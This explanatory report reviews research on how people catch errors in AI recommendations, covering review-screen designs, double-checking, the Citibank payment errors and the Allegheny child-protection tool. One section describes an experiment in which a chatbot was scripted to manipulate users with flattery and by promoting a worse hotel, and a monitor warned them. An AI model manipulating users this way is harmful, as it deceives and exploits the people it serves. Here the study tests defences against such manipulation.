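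## Which changes to the review screen help people catch errors?

*Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts most of the changes designers have proposed to the screens where people review AI output into two groups. Some get reviewers to weigh the evidence themselves, while others tell them more about the AI, by explaining its answer or showing how certain it is. Both are meant to reduce over-reliance, which researchers usually measure as how often people accept wrong AI output. That measure leaves out correct output that people reject, so the false override rate matters too.

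### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a "diagnostic time-out" to interrupt a snap judgement. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing, because they push people to think analytically when they make a decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They suspected that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead form a general view of whether to follow the AI.

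The researchers tested this on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI got the first step wrong in a quarter of the questions. In two of the designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was low. The three forcing designs respectively made participants answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table shows the results for the first step.

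| | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%, but only about half of those overrides led to the right ingredient. People with no AI still did much better on the same questions. On the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, people followed wrong advice 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, which was not a significant difference.

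Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. That gap may be noise, but if it is real, forcing would slightly lower overall accuracy with an AI that is wrong in only 10% of cases.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works best. The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work got the full decision right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For other people, the rise from 3% without forcing to 6% with it was not statistically significant.

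People who answer before seeing the AI's answer can also hold on to their own mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 people had answered first and the AI then disagreed. People who had been more confident were less likely to switch to the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75), after adjusting for whether each answer was correct. A caseworker who confidently misreads a payslip may therefore ignore an AI that read it correctly.

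The main drawback is the extra time. Waiting thirty seconds on each of 120 claims a day adds up to an hour, and reviewers who decide first must do much of the work that the AI was supposed to save them. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six obstacles on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One obstacle made participants draft their own response before the chatbot replied. All six increased workload and task time compared with an ordinary chatbot. Users may also dislike these designs. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less.

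### Questions about the AI's work

A screen can also show reviewers questions before letting them continue. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan. Another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions.

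According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. They did significantly better than the "what if" questions but not significantly better than no questions, which is the comparison that would matter to a benefits office. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, even though the group that got them accepted the most faulty work. None of the versions significantly changed reported workload.

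In the raw results, the group with questions about assumptions was the most accurate. But in an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, its odds of being accurate were 55% lower than those of the group without questions. This analysis also reversed the difference between tasks, making people appear more accurate on the faulty drafts than on the sound ones. Perhaps it estimated the odds of a wrong answer instead of a right one, in which case the questions helped. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

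Results from professional settings are not encouraging either. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation is meant to help a caseworker spot faulty reasoning, but reading one carefully takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people may instead treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. In the dermatology experiment, physicians gave up correct answers more often when they thought a source supported the AI, which fits this argument.

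*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested several formats for AI suggestions on tutors and members of the public making decisions about teaching. When the AI gave only a label and that label was wrong, tutors were also wrong 66% of the time, and the public 75.5%. People without AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on those questions than people who saw suggestions in any format. Highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on over-reliance, and another kind of explanation increased it.

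Explanations seem to help when they make checking easy. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a set of five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. An explanation such as "Income appears to exceed the threshold" leaves the caseworker to redo the calculation, whereas "€900 a month, from line 4 of the March payslip", with a link to that line, lets her check the figure in a few seconds. That check would expose a misread number, but not a relevant document the AI had overlooked.

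Confidence scores could direct a reviewer's attention to the doubtful claims, but in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding a score to an explanation made no significant difference. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a more favourable study of housing estimates, in which a displayed score brought people's trust closer to the AI's actual reliability. That result is useful, but it doesn't measure how many errors people caught.

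The confidence score also helps less when the AI gives high scores to claims it got wrong. Suppose the AI gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong and marks 200 as uncertain, including 60 of the wrong ones. A caseworker who examines only the marked claims can catch at most 60 errors, and the high scores on the other claims may reassure her that the remaining 40 are correct. Those 40 would include any claim where the AI misread the income but gave a high score.

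### General warnings and personal responsibility

The easiest change is to tell reviewers that the AI makes mistakes, or that they are responsible for the decision. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested both messages in *Check the box!* with 93 people, nearly all of them students. For each of two jobs, participants selected five of ten applicants with the help of an AI's ratings. The researchers had made the AI overrate two applicants and underrate one. One group read that errors might occur and that they should check all relevant information. Another read that data protection law made them responsible for verifying the ratings, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

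The warning about errors made people check more. For the first job, those who received it visited an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second job, the warning significantly increased only how much they looked at transcripts of a chatbot's conversations with applicants, which did not reveal any of the planted errors.

Neither message significantly improved the selections. The warned group picked an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants for each job, while the control group picked 4.10 for one and 4.46 for the other, so there was little room for improvement. Still, the warned group rated their decisions more highly (4.26 out of 5, against 3.72). Part of that rating came from questions about how thoroughly they had checked, but it is a concern if a message makes staff more satisfied with their decisions without improving them.

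The message about responsibility made people feel more responsible but did not significantly increase checking. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that participants may already expect the researchers to evaluate them. They also cite research in which people performed better when they had to account for how they reached a decision, but not when they had to account for its outcome. By that reasoning, "Which document did you use for the income?" is a better question than "Do you accept responsibility for this refusal?"

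### Warnings at the right moment

The *AI Watchdog* experiment tested more specific warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to manipulate participants at ten points, for example with flattery or by promoting a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. A separate program monitored the conversation. In two of the five groups, when it detected manipulation, an animated dog barked and participants saw a message with the name of the suspected tactic and a prompt to reconsider.

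| Group (30 people each) | Followed the manipulative advice | Significantly different from control? |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention (control) | 71.7% | n/a |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | No |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% | No |
| Timely warning that participants could dismiss | 53.7% | Yes |
| Timely warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | No |

The dismissible warning clearly changed some choices, as 13% of those who received it chose the worse hotel, compared with half of the control group. The researchers had predicted that requiring a reply would work best, but it did not significantly reduce compliance. The two versions did not differ significantly from each other either, and groups of 30 are too small to show whether requiring a reply made the warning less effective.

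No intervention significantly increased the flagging of manipulative messages, which was the study's primary outcome. Four in five participants never flagged one. People who received the dismissible warning resisted the advice more often but did not report greater awareness of manipulation.

Two limitations of the study matter more for a benefits office. The compliance rate covers only the manipulative advice, so it would also have fallen if the warnings had made people suspicious of good suggestions. The session lasted only 30 to 40 minutes, so the study doesn't show whether people would keep heeding the warnings. About a third of the alerts in the dismissible group appeared where the researchers had not scripted any manipulation. A caseworker who saw that many false alarms every day might soon dismiss them all, as doctors do with irrelevant drug alerts.

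### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Requiring reviewers to give a reason only when they override a recommendation favours agreement. Requiring a reason for agreement too removes this imbalance, but most of the extra writing would be about correct recommendations.

There is little evidence that giving reasons improves decisions. None of the three forcing designs in the 2021 experiment on meals made people consider why the AI might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the experiment that way. The closest tests are the written reply in *AI Watchdog* and the announced justification in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, and neither produced a significant benefit. Neither study compared requiring reasons only for overrides with requiring them for every decision.

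Free text is also easy to fake. When Chen and Gero required chatbot prompts of at least 20 words, they found the rule so easy to bypass that they added a check for repeated sentences. The benefits office could instead ask for the monthly income and the document that proves it. An entry such as "€900, March payslip" is quicker to write than a paragraph, and an auditor can check whether it is true.

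### Planted errors

Airport screeners may look at thousands of bags without seeing a bomb. Threat image projection addresses this by inserting artificial images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. The screener presses a button when she sees a threat, and the software then shows whether the image was artificial. It also alerts her if she misses an artificial image. The airport gets a record of hits and misses, and the screener has a reason to keep looking because she encounters threats more often.

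The benefits office could create the planted errors that the EDPS recommends by altering copies of old claims so that the AI's recommendation is wrong. Two a day among 120 claims would take about seven minutes of a caseworker's time. After 20 working days, she would have reviewed 40. If she caught 30, her estimated catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. That estimate is precise enough to identify a serious problem, but not to rank colleagues whose results differ by a few points.

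The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones. Beck and colleagues found that people caught misspelt numbers far more often than errors that required knowing the rules, so an office that planted only typing mistakes would overestimate how many of the AI's errors its caseworkers catch. The office should also include old claims on which the AI was right, to measure the false override rate. The letter program has to be able to recognise the planted claims, but caseworkers should not be able to tell them from real ones.

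Planted errors make attention easy to measure, but it is unclear whether they sustain it in claims work. Kupfer et al. and Ghosh et al. planted errors only to test other changes. Bag screening also differs from claims work, since a screener can see a gun in the image, whereas a caseworker may have to compare three documents. Staff might resent the tests as a trap, particularly if managers use the results to discipline them.

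### Eight tutors over three months

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, so they cannot show what happens when reviewing becomes routine. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, saying how the assistant should have behaved.

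By the first workshop, after six weeks, tutors were calling the work boring, tiring and tedious. In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes based on the tutors' complaints and on *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, which combines research on job design with four workshops where people checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants in those workshops often checked every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The paper's twelve considerations aim to make the work stimulating, keep the load tolerable, give people a sense of mastery and autonomy, and connect them with others.

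Tutors most valued a filter and a sharing page. The filter let them choose conversations by features such as length, which made the work less monotonous. The sharing page let them show interesting conversations to one another, which one tutor said created a sense of community. Tutors also liked receiving comments on their feedback, but wanted them more often. They made less use of a list for saving conversations, and some intervened more directly by using a tool to message students. Tutors were more positive about the social side of the work in the discussions than in the questionnaires, where all but one rated it as no more sociable than before, or less.

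The tutors continued to doubt that their interventions mattered, with good reason. The lecturer wanted to check their feedback before letting it affect students, so the researchers used it only once, to revise the assistant's instructions in week nine. Comments the tutors wrote after that did not improve the assistant. They also rarely learned whether a student had benefited. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen cannot make up for these problems in how the university organised the oversight.

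The tutors also had no shared standard for what counted as a mistake. One tutor noticed that they had criticised a behaviour in one conversation and then its opposite in another. A screen can display a standard and show where tutors disagree, but the teaching staff have to decide what the assistant should do.

The study measured the tutors' experience of the work but not how many of the assistant's errors they found, and the tutors used the new screen for only about three weeks. The filter would also need changing for benefit claims, because somebody has to decide every claim, however dull, whereas tutors could skip most of the 2,493 interactions. The office could let caseworkers group similar claims or choose which to review first, but not leave any unread.

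### A redesigned screen for the benefits office

On the new screen, the caseworker first sees the documents without the AI's recommendation. The server sends the recommendation to her browser only after she has entered the income and a provisional decision. The state machine can enforce this order with an extra status, "first answer recorded", before "decided". Merely hiding the recommendation on the page would not be enough, just as it is not enough to hide the button for finalising exceptions.

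In the table, "tested" means a randomised experiment found that the feature, or a group of designs that included it, reduced how often people followed wrong advice. "Partly tested" means the results were mixed, or researchers tested something similar or measured something other than errors. None of the experiments used benefit claims.

| Feature | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| She answers before seeing the recommendation | Tested | Forcing designs reduced agreement with wrong advice on the first choice, but did not improve overall accuracy |
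| A notice she can dismiss appears if her income figure differs from the AI's | Partly tested | Timely warnings worked against a manipulative chatbot |
| Each of the AI's figures links to the line it came from | Partly tested | Explanations helped when they made checking easier than doing the task |
| The screen shows no confidence score | Partly tested | A score did not help in the meal experiment, but improved trust in a housing study |
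| She names the deciding figure and document, whether or not she agrees with the AI | Untested | Two related requirements had no significant benefit |
| She reviews two planted errors a day and sees the results | Untested | Experiments used planted errors to measure attention, not to sustain it |
| She can share a puzzling claim with colleagues | Partly tested | Tutors valued sharing, but the study did not count errors |
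| A monthly report shows which of her overrides led to changes in the AI | Untested | Tutors wanted to see their impact, but received only one update |

Having caseworkers decide before they see the AI's recommendation is the best supported of these features and probably the slowest. If it adds a minute to each claim, it adds two hours to a day of 120 claims. To save time, the server should require it only for claims selected by facts that do not depend on the recommendation, such as whether the family already receives the payment, and for a random sample of the rest. If the office required it only when the AI recommended a refusal, caseworkers would learn that being asked to decide first meant the AI had recommended a refusal.

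Caseworkers could also enter any answer just to see the AI's. A run of identical first answers, each entered within two seconds, would suggest that someone is doing this. Requiring the income figure makes this workaround harder, since an invented figure will usually differ from the AI's and trigger the notice.

The sharing button should work only after the caseworker has recorded her first answer. Otherwise she might ask a colleague before forming a view, and defer to the colleague instead of the AI.

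## Does requiring a second approver help?

If one caseworker misses some of the AI's mistakes, the benefits office can require a second person to approve each refusal. The server can easily enforce this rule, but how many more mistakes the second person catches depends largely on whether both people miss the same ones.

Suppose each approver misses a share *m* of the AI's wrong recommendations, and either of them can stop a refusal. A mistake gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens to *m*² of the mistakes, so two people who each miss 30% together miss only 9%. If their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

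*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If each approver misses 30% of the mistakes and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195, or 19.5% of the mistakes. The second term is the covariance, which measures how much more often both approvers miss the same mistake than they would if their misses were independent.

| Correlation between misses | Mistakes that both miss (of 100) | Mistakes that only the second approver catches |
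|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 |

### Why two people miss the same mistakes

Some mistakes are harder to spot than others, so two approvers can tend to miss the same ones even if neither influences the other. Suppose each approver misses 10% of easy mistakes and 50% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Both approvers will then miss 1% of the easy mistakes and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. If their misses were uncorrelated, that figure would be 9%. The correlation here is about 0.19. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports a cancer-diagnosis experiment in which groups were less accurate than they would have been if their members' judgements had been independent. This was true in every condition, with or without AI.

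Seeing the same AI recommendation can raise the correlation further. If the AI misreads an income and links to the wrong line of the payslip, both approvers start from the same wrong figure, even if they never talk to each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI advice as a new form of social influence, because many people privately consult one authoritative source.

Past AI use does not necessarily make people's mistakes more alike. In the cancer experiment, participants who had AI help on 15 cases and then lost it shared fewer errors on the next 15 than participants who had not had help. The office should probably worry more about both approvers seeing the AI's answer to the claim they are reviewing.

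### What happens when the approvers disagree

If either of two approvers can override the AI, they will also override more of its correct recommendations. Suppose the AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, and each approver misses 30% of the wrong recommendations and overrides 5% of the correct ones. One approver leaves 30 mistakes and adds 45, for 75 wrong decisions. Two independent approvers leave only 9 mistakes but add about 88, for 97 wrong decisions. The office can avoid many of these added mistakes by re-examining a claim when the approvers disagree, instead of automatically overriding the AI.

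Requiring both approvers to agree before a refusal goes out prevents some wrongful refusals but also blocks some correct ones. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) traces the analysis of this trade-off to work by Sah and Stiglitz in the 1980s, and proposes a different procedure. A person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

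*Beyond AI advice* (2026), by the same research group, compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice. The study combined recorded judgements from ten earlier datasets instead of assembling real teams. The datasets covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. The tie-breaking procedure was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than AI advice, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

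However, the tiebreaker system was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. When the AI wrongly disagreed with the first person, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who received the AI's advice directly kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The tiebreakers had not seen the AI's answer, so they can't have been deferring to it. They tended to make the same mistakes as the AI independently.

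The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. But the benefits office wants a second approver mainly to catch wrongful refusals, and under this procedure the second approver would never see a case where the first approver and the AI made the same mistake. The second approver could also undo a correct override by the first.

Another option is to show the caseworker a colleague's opinion and let her decide. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in *Does More Advice Help?* with 428 people who judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help. Those who also saw another person's answer accepted the AI's wrong advice less often but rejected its correct advice more often. Their accuracy did not change significantly, and they took longer. In a second experiment with 516 people, the effects were similar when participants were told the second opinion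 came from another AI, so its content seems to have mattered more than its source.

### Do people try less hard when someone else is checking?

The formula assumes that an approver works as carefully with a partner as alone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether pairs resist automation bias better than individuals, using a simulated flight task like the one in their earlier experiment. The 144 students worked as 48 pairs and 48 individuals. The computer failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, as Skitka describes in the NASA report.

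A second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two independent monitors had each missed 31% of the events, together they would have missed about 10%. The experiment was probably large enough to detect a benefit of that size, though it could have missed a smaller one.

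However, the second crew member was not a full second approver, because only the pilot could press the buttons and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work on. Telling participants about automation bias and how to avoid it did help. It reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not help them notice unannounced events. Adding the word "Verify" to the computer's instructions had no significant effect on either outcome.

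A possible explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. Domeinski and colleagues found that people put in less effort when a second person was also monitoring an automated system. A later experiment, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, found that people who shared the monitoring checked the automation less and detected 25% fewer of its failures than people working alone, so the team did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the team did better.

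A similar loss of effort could make two approvers worse than one. If a caseworker catches 70% of mistakes when working alone, a 25% reduction would lower her catch rate to 52.5%. Two such caseworkers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 would both miss about 35% of the mistakes, compared with 30% for one working alone.

### Nurses who check each other's doses

Hospitals have decades of experience with double-checking. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. They distinguished independent checks from primed checks, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other. For example, a nurse primes the check if she says "this is five millilitres, as ordered" before her colleague has read the order.

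Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent check for only 1% (36 doses). The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none, so an auditor who counted signatures would have found nearly complete compliance.

Where the policy required a double-check, doing one was not significantly associated with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The paper concludes that primed checks conferred no benefit, which is a little too strong, because the interval is compatible with the odds of an error falling by about a third. There were only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about their effect. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, so even a modest benefit would have taken a lot of time to achieve.

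When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, errors were less likely (odds ratio 0.71) and potentially less severe. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have a reason to. But the researchers did not assign the checks at random, and nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful anyway.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, suggests how primed checks become normal. Two nurses had to sign for each medicine, and a primed check let them do so despite shortages of staff and time. Some nurses also thought a familiar medicine didn't need a second check. One said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A caseworker who approves her colleague's thirtieth refusal of the morning may reason the same way.

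### Three approvals at Citibank

In August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a transaction that mistakenly sent out nearly $900 million. No AI was involved. The account of these events in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, comes largely from the trial judge's findings.

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August, some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of a new one. For administrative convenience, Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to do this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account"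 to keep it in the bank.

Citibank required three people to approve such a transaction, a procedure it called "six-eye" approval. A "maker" entered the payment and a "checker" verified it. Both worked for Wipro, a contractor based in India. An "approver", a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, made the final check.

By default, Flexcube sent payments out of the bank. To keep the principal inside, the maker had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". The maker filled in only the first, and all three people believed this was enough. Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning did not include the amount. It looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave.

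The lenders received their principal three years early, when the loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value. Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back, but some lenders kept about $500 million. The trial judge ruled that they could keep it. In September 2022 the appeals court vacated that judgment because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment.

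The approval control worked as specified, since three authorised people signed before the money went out. But all three had the same false belief about what the screen would do, so the second and third approvals added no protection against this mistake. The checker had also told the maker to process the transaction, so the checker's review was hardly independent.

A screen that displayed "$894 million will leave the bank" might have prevented the payment. The benefits office could label its button "Stop €640 a month from 1 March" instead of "Approve". The court had no reason to count the wrong payments that the procedure had stopped, so the case does not show that three approvals are generally useless.

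### When a second approver should add protection

A second approver is more likely to catch what the first one missed if she forms an initial judgement independently, has different information, or has a different incentive. Software can enforce some of these conditions.

| Condition | What software can enforce | What depends on the office |
|---|---|---|
| Separate first judgement | She records an answer before the server shows her the AI's recommendation or her colleague's decision | Whether the two discuss the claim beforehand |
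| Different information | Each approver has to open a different source | Whether a reliable second source exists |
| Different incentive | The system assigns partners at random and reports each person's results separately | Targets, pay, and how managers treat someone who objects |

The first condition is the easiest to enforce. For medicines, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse check the dose against the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. The benefits office's redesigned screen already hides the AI's recommendation until a caseworker has answered, and the server could hide her colleague's decision in the same way. The log should record both first answers and when each person saw the other's, to show whether one person copied the other or both made the same mistake independently. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) shows that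 a record of two matching public decisions can hide this difference.

Another mistake at Citibank, also without AI, shows the value of checking different information. In April 2024 the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 (Gandel and Franklin, 2025, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*). An employee had to use a rarely used back-up screen and did not delete the 15 zeros already in the amount field. A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and found the error 90 minutes after the transaction posted. No money left the bank, and *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) reports that, according to Citi, a payment of that size could not have gone out.

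The benefits office could have its second approver check the income against the employer's tax return instead of rereading the payslip. That would catch a misread payslip, but not a wrong figure that the employer had put on both documents.

Incentives are the hardest to enforce through software. The monitoring experiment suggests that individual feedback helps, and the system can provide it by telling each caseworker which planted errors she caught. But if both approvers have a target of 120 claims a day, each has a reason to rely on the other to read the file.

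The office could also use planted errors to estimate the correlation. If caseworkers each miss 30% of them and both members of a pair miss 20%, the correlation is (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.5. A precise estimate would need many planted errors. With 100, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.15 to 0.9, even if the office knew the individual miss rate exactly. With 400, it would still run from about 0.3 to 0.7.

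## How has human review worked in real organisations?

Many organisations know their override rate, but few know their catch rate. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, the override rate is

*r* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The same override rate can result from excellent review or almost none. Suppose two offices each override 3% of the AI's recommendations, and neither ever overrides a correct one.

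| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 3% | 30% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 10% |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0% | 27% |

The override rate *r* becomes more useful once someone has independently measured the AI's error rate *e*. Reviewers have to override a recommendation to catch a mistake, so the catch rate can't be higher than *r*/*e*. If the AI is wrong on 10% of claims and caseworkers override 3%, they catch at most 30% of its mistakes. If they override 15%, at least a third of the recommendations they override are correct.

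### The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for people who suspect that a child is being mistreated. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse. For most other reports, which mainly concern neglect, hotline staff decide whether to investigate.

Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that draws on county records such as earlier reports, court cases and jail stays. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20. The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the child would be removed from home. Later versions predict only removal within two years.

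A call screener speaks to the caller, looks up the family's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, the software defaults to an investigation, and only a supervisor can override this. Since late 2018, the software has also recommended against investigating some low-scoring families without young children. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that investigating one of these families does not require a supervisor's approval. The design therefore makes it harder to dismiss a high-scoring report than to investigate a low-scoring one. That is reasonable if missing a child in danger is worse than an unnecessary investigation, although an investigation is a serious intrusion.

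*Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), from Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS), reports in a footnote that staff followed the tool's default to investigate in 61% of cases between 1 December 2016 and 29 November 2018. They therefore overrode it in 39%. A 2024 DHS research review cites a lower override rate from a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of these defaults. The two sources may have covered different periods or counted different reports.

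Neither figure measures how much the default influenced staff, because they would have investigated many of these families anyway. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the scores the tool would have given reports made before its introduction. Staff had investigated 65% of the reports that would have triggered the default. From August 2016 to December 2017, with the tool in use, they investigated 77% of such reports. The investigation rate for other reports fell from 61% to 49%. The tool seems to have changed which families staff investigated, but the 77% rate overstates its effect.

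We can't work out the catch rate from the 39% override rate either, because it is unclear which recommendations were wrong. The tool predicts removal from home, while staff also consider how serious the current allegation is. A supervisor might reasonably dismiss a trivial complaint about a family with a long history. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, compare judging staff by the tool's predictions to scoring players on a game they aren't playing. Their accuracy comparison also reversed when the county supplied corrected data. The tool alone was more accurate than staff using it in the original data (51.0% against 46.5%), but slightly less accurate in the corrected data (48.4% against 50.4%).

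### When the tool showed the wrong scores

A software fault provided a better test of whether staff exercised judgement. Until February 2019, the tool sometimes treated parts of a family's history as zero even though the county had records of them. Cheng and Chouldechova note in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) that screeners did not know about the fault but could see the correct records in the county's databases.

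Fogliato and colleagues compared the scores that staff saw with the scores the model gave when later run on corrected data. Of 10,946 reports, the score on the screen was too low in 53%, too high in 24% and right in 22%. Most of the differences were small, with only 10% of scores off by more than five points. But of the 2,849 reports that should have triggered the default, 1,958 (69%) did not.

Staff investigated these 1,958 reports about as often as the ones that triggered the default. More generally, they were more likely to investigate a family whose score was too low than one with the same corrected score and no error. The odds were about 70% higher after adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. These investigations also led to services or a reopened case more often, which suggests they were justified.

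However, the fault was systematic. It tended to hide a family's history, so families whose scores were too low may have had problems that the corrected score did not fully reflect. The results are good evidence that staff used information other than the number on the screen, but they don't show that anyone realised the number was wrong.

The fault caused the opposite error, wrongly triggering the default, in only 41 reports. Staff would have needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss these. The odds that staff investigated them were about 2.4 times as high as for similar reports without the default, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias, but the difference in investigations was not significant at the paper's 1% threshold (p = 0.02).

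Besides automation bias, another possible explanation is that a screener doubted the score but decided that asking a supervisor to override it was too much trouble. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. According to the county's 2024 review, some screeners told the researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. A clearer warning about automation bias would not help with either problem.

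Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why staff coped well with scores that were too low. Staff could check the original records and had time to do so, and many had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova report that taking a call and completing the report took 25 to 35 minutes on average. They also tested the second explanation and found that screeners who joined after the tool's introduction followed its scores more closely than senior colleagues did, but they found no evidence that these screeners were worse at compensating for the fault. This makes access to the records the more plausible explanation, though the researchers could not test it because every screener had access.

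Screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, so understanding the tool probably wasn't the reason. Some reran it with slightly different entries to find out how it worked.

### What later evaluations found

The county commissioned two evaluations from researchers at Stanford University. The first, published in 2019, compared about 31,000 children reported before the county introduced the tool with about 34,000 reported afterwards. Staff did not investigate a larger share of children, but more of the investigations found a child who needed help. Children whom staff decided not to investigate were no less likely to be reported again within two months. The evaluation found no evidence that individual screeners had become more consistent, although it could have detected only a very large change.

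The second evaluation covered October 2019 to March 2021. According to the summary in Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), staff became less likely to investigate low-risk children and substantially more likely to investigate high-risk ones. The share of investigations that led to services fell by 20%. The tool was probably not the main cause of this fall, because the share fell almost as much (18.4%) for abuse reports, which the county has to investigate whatever the score.

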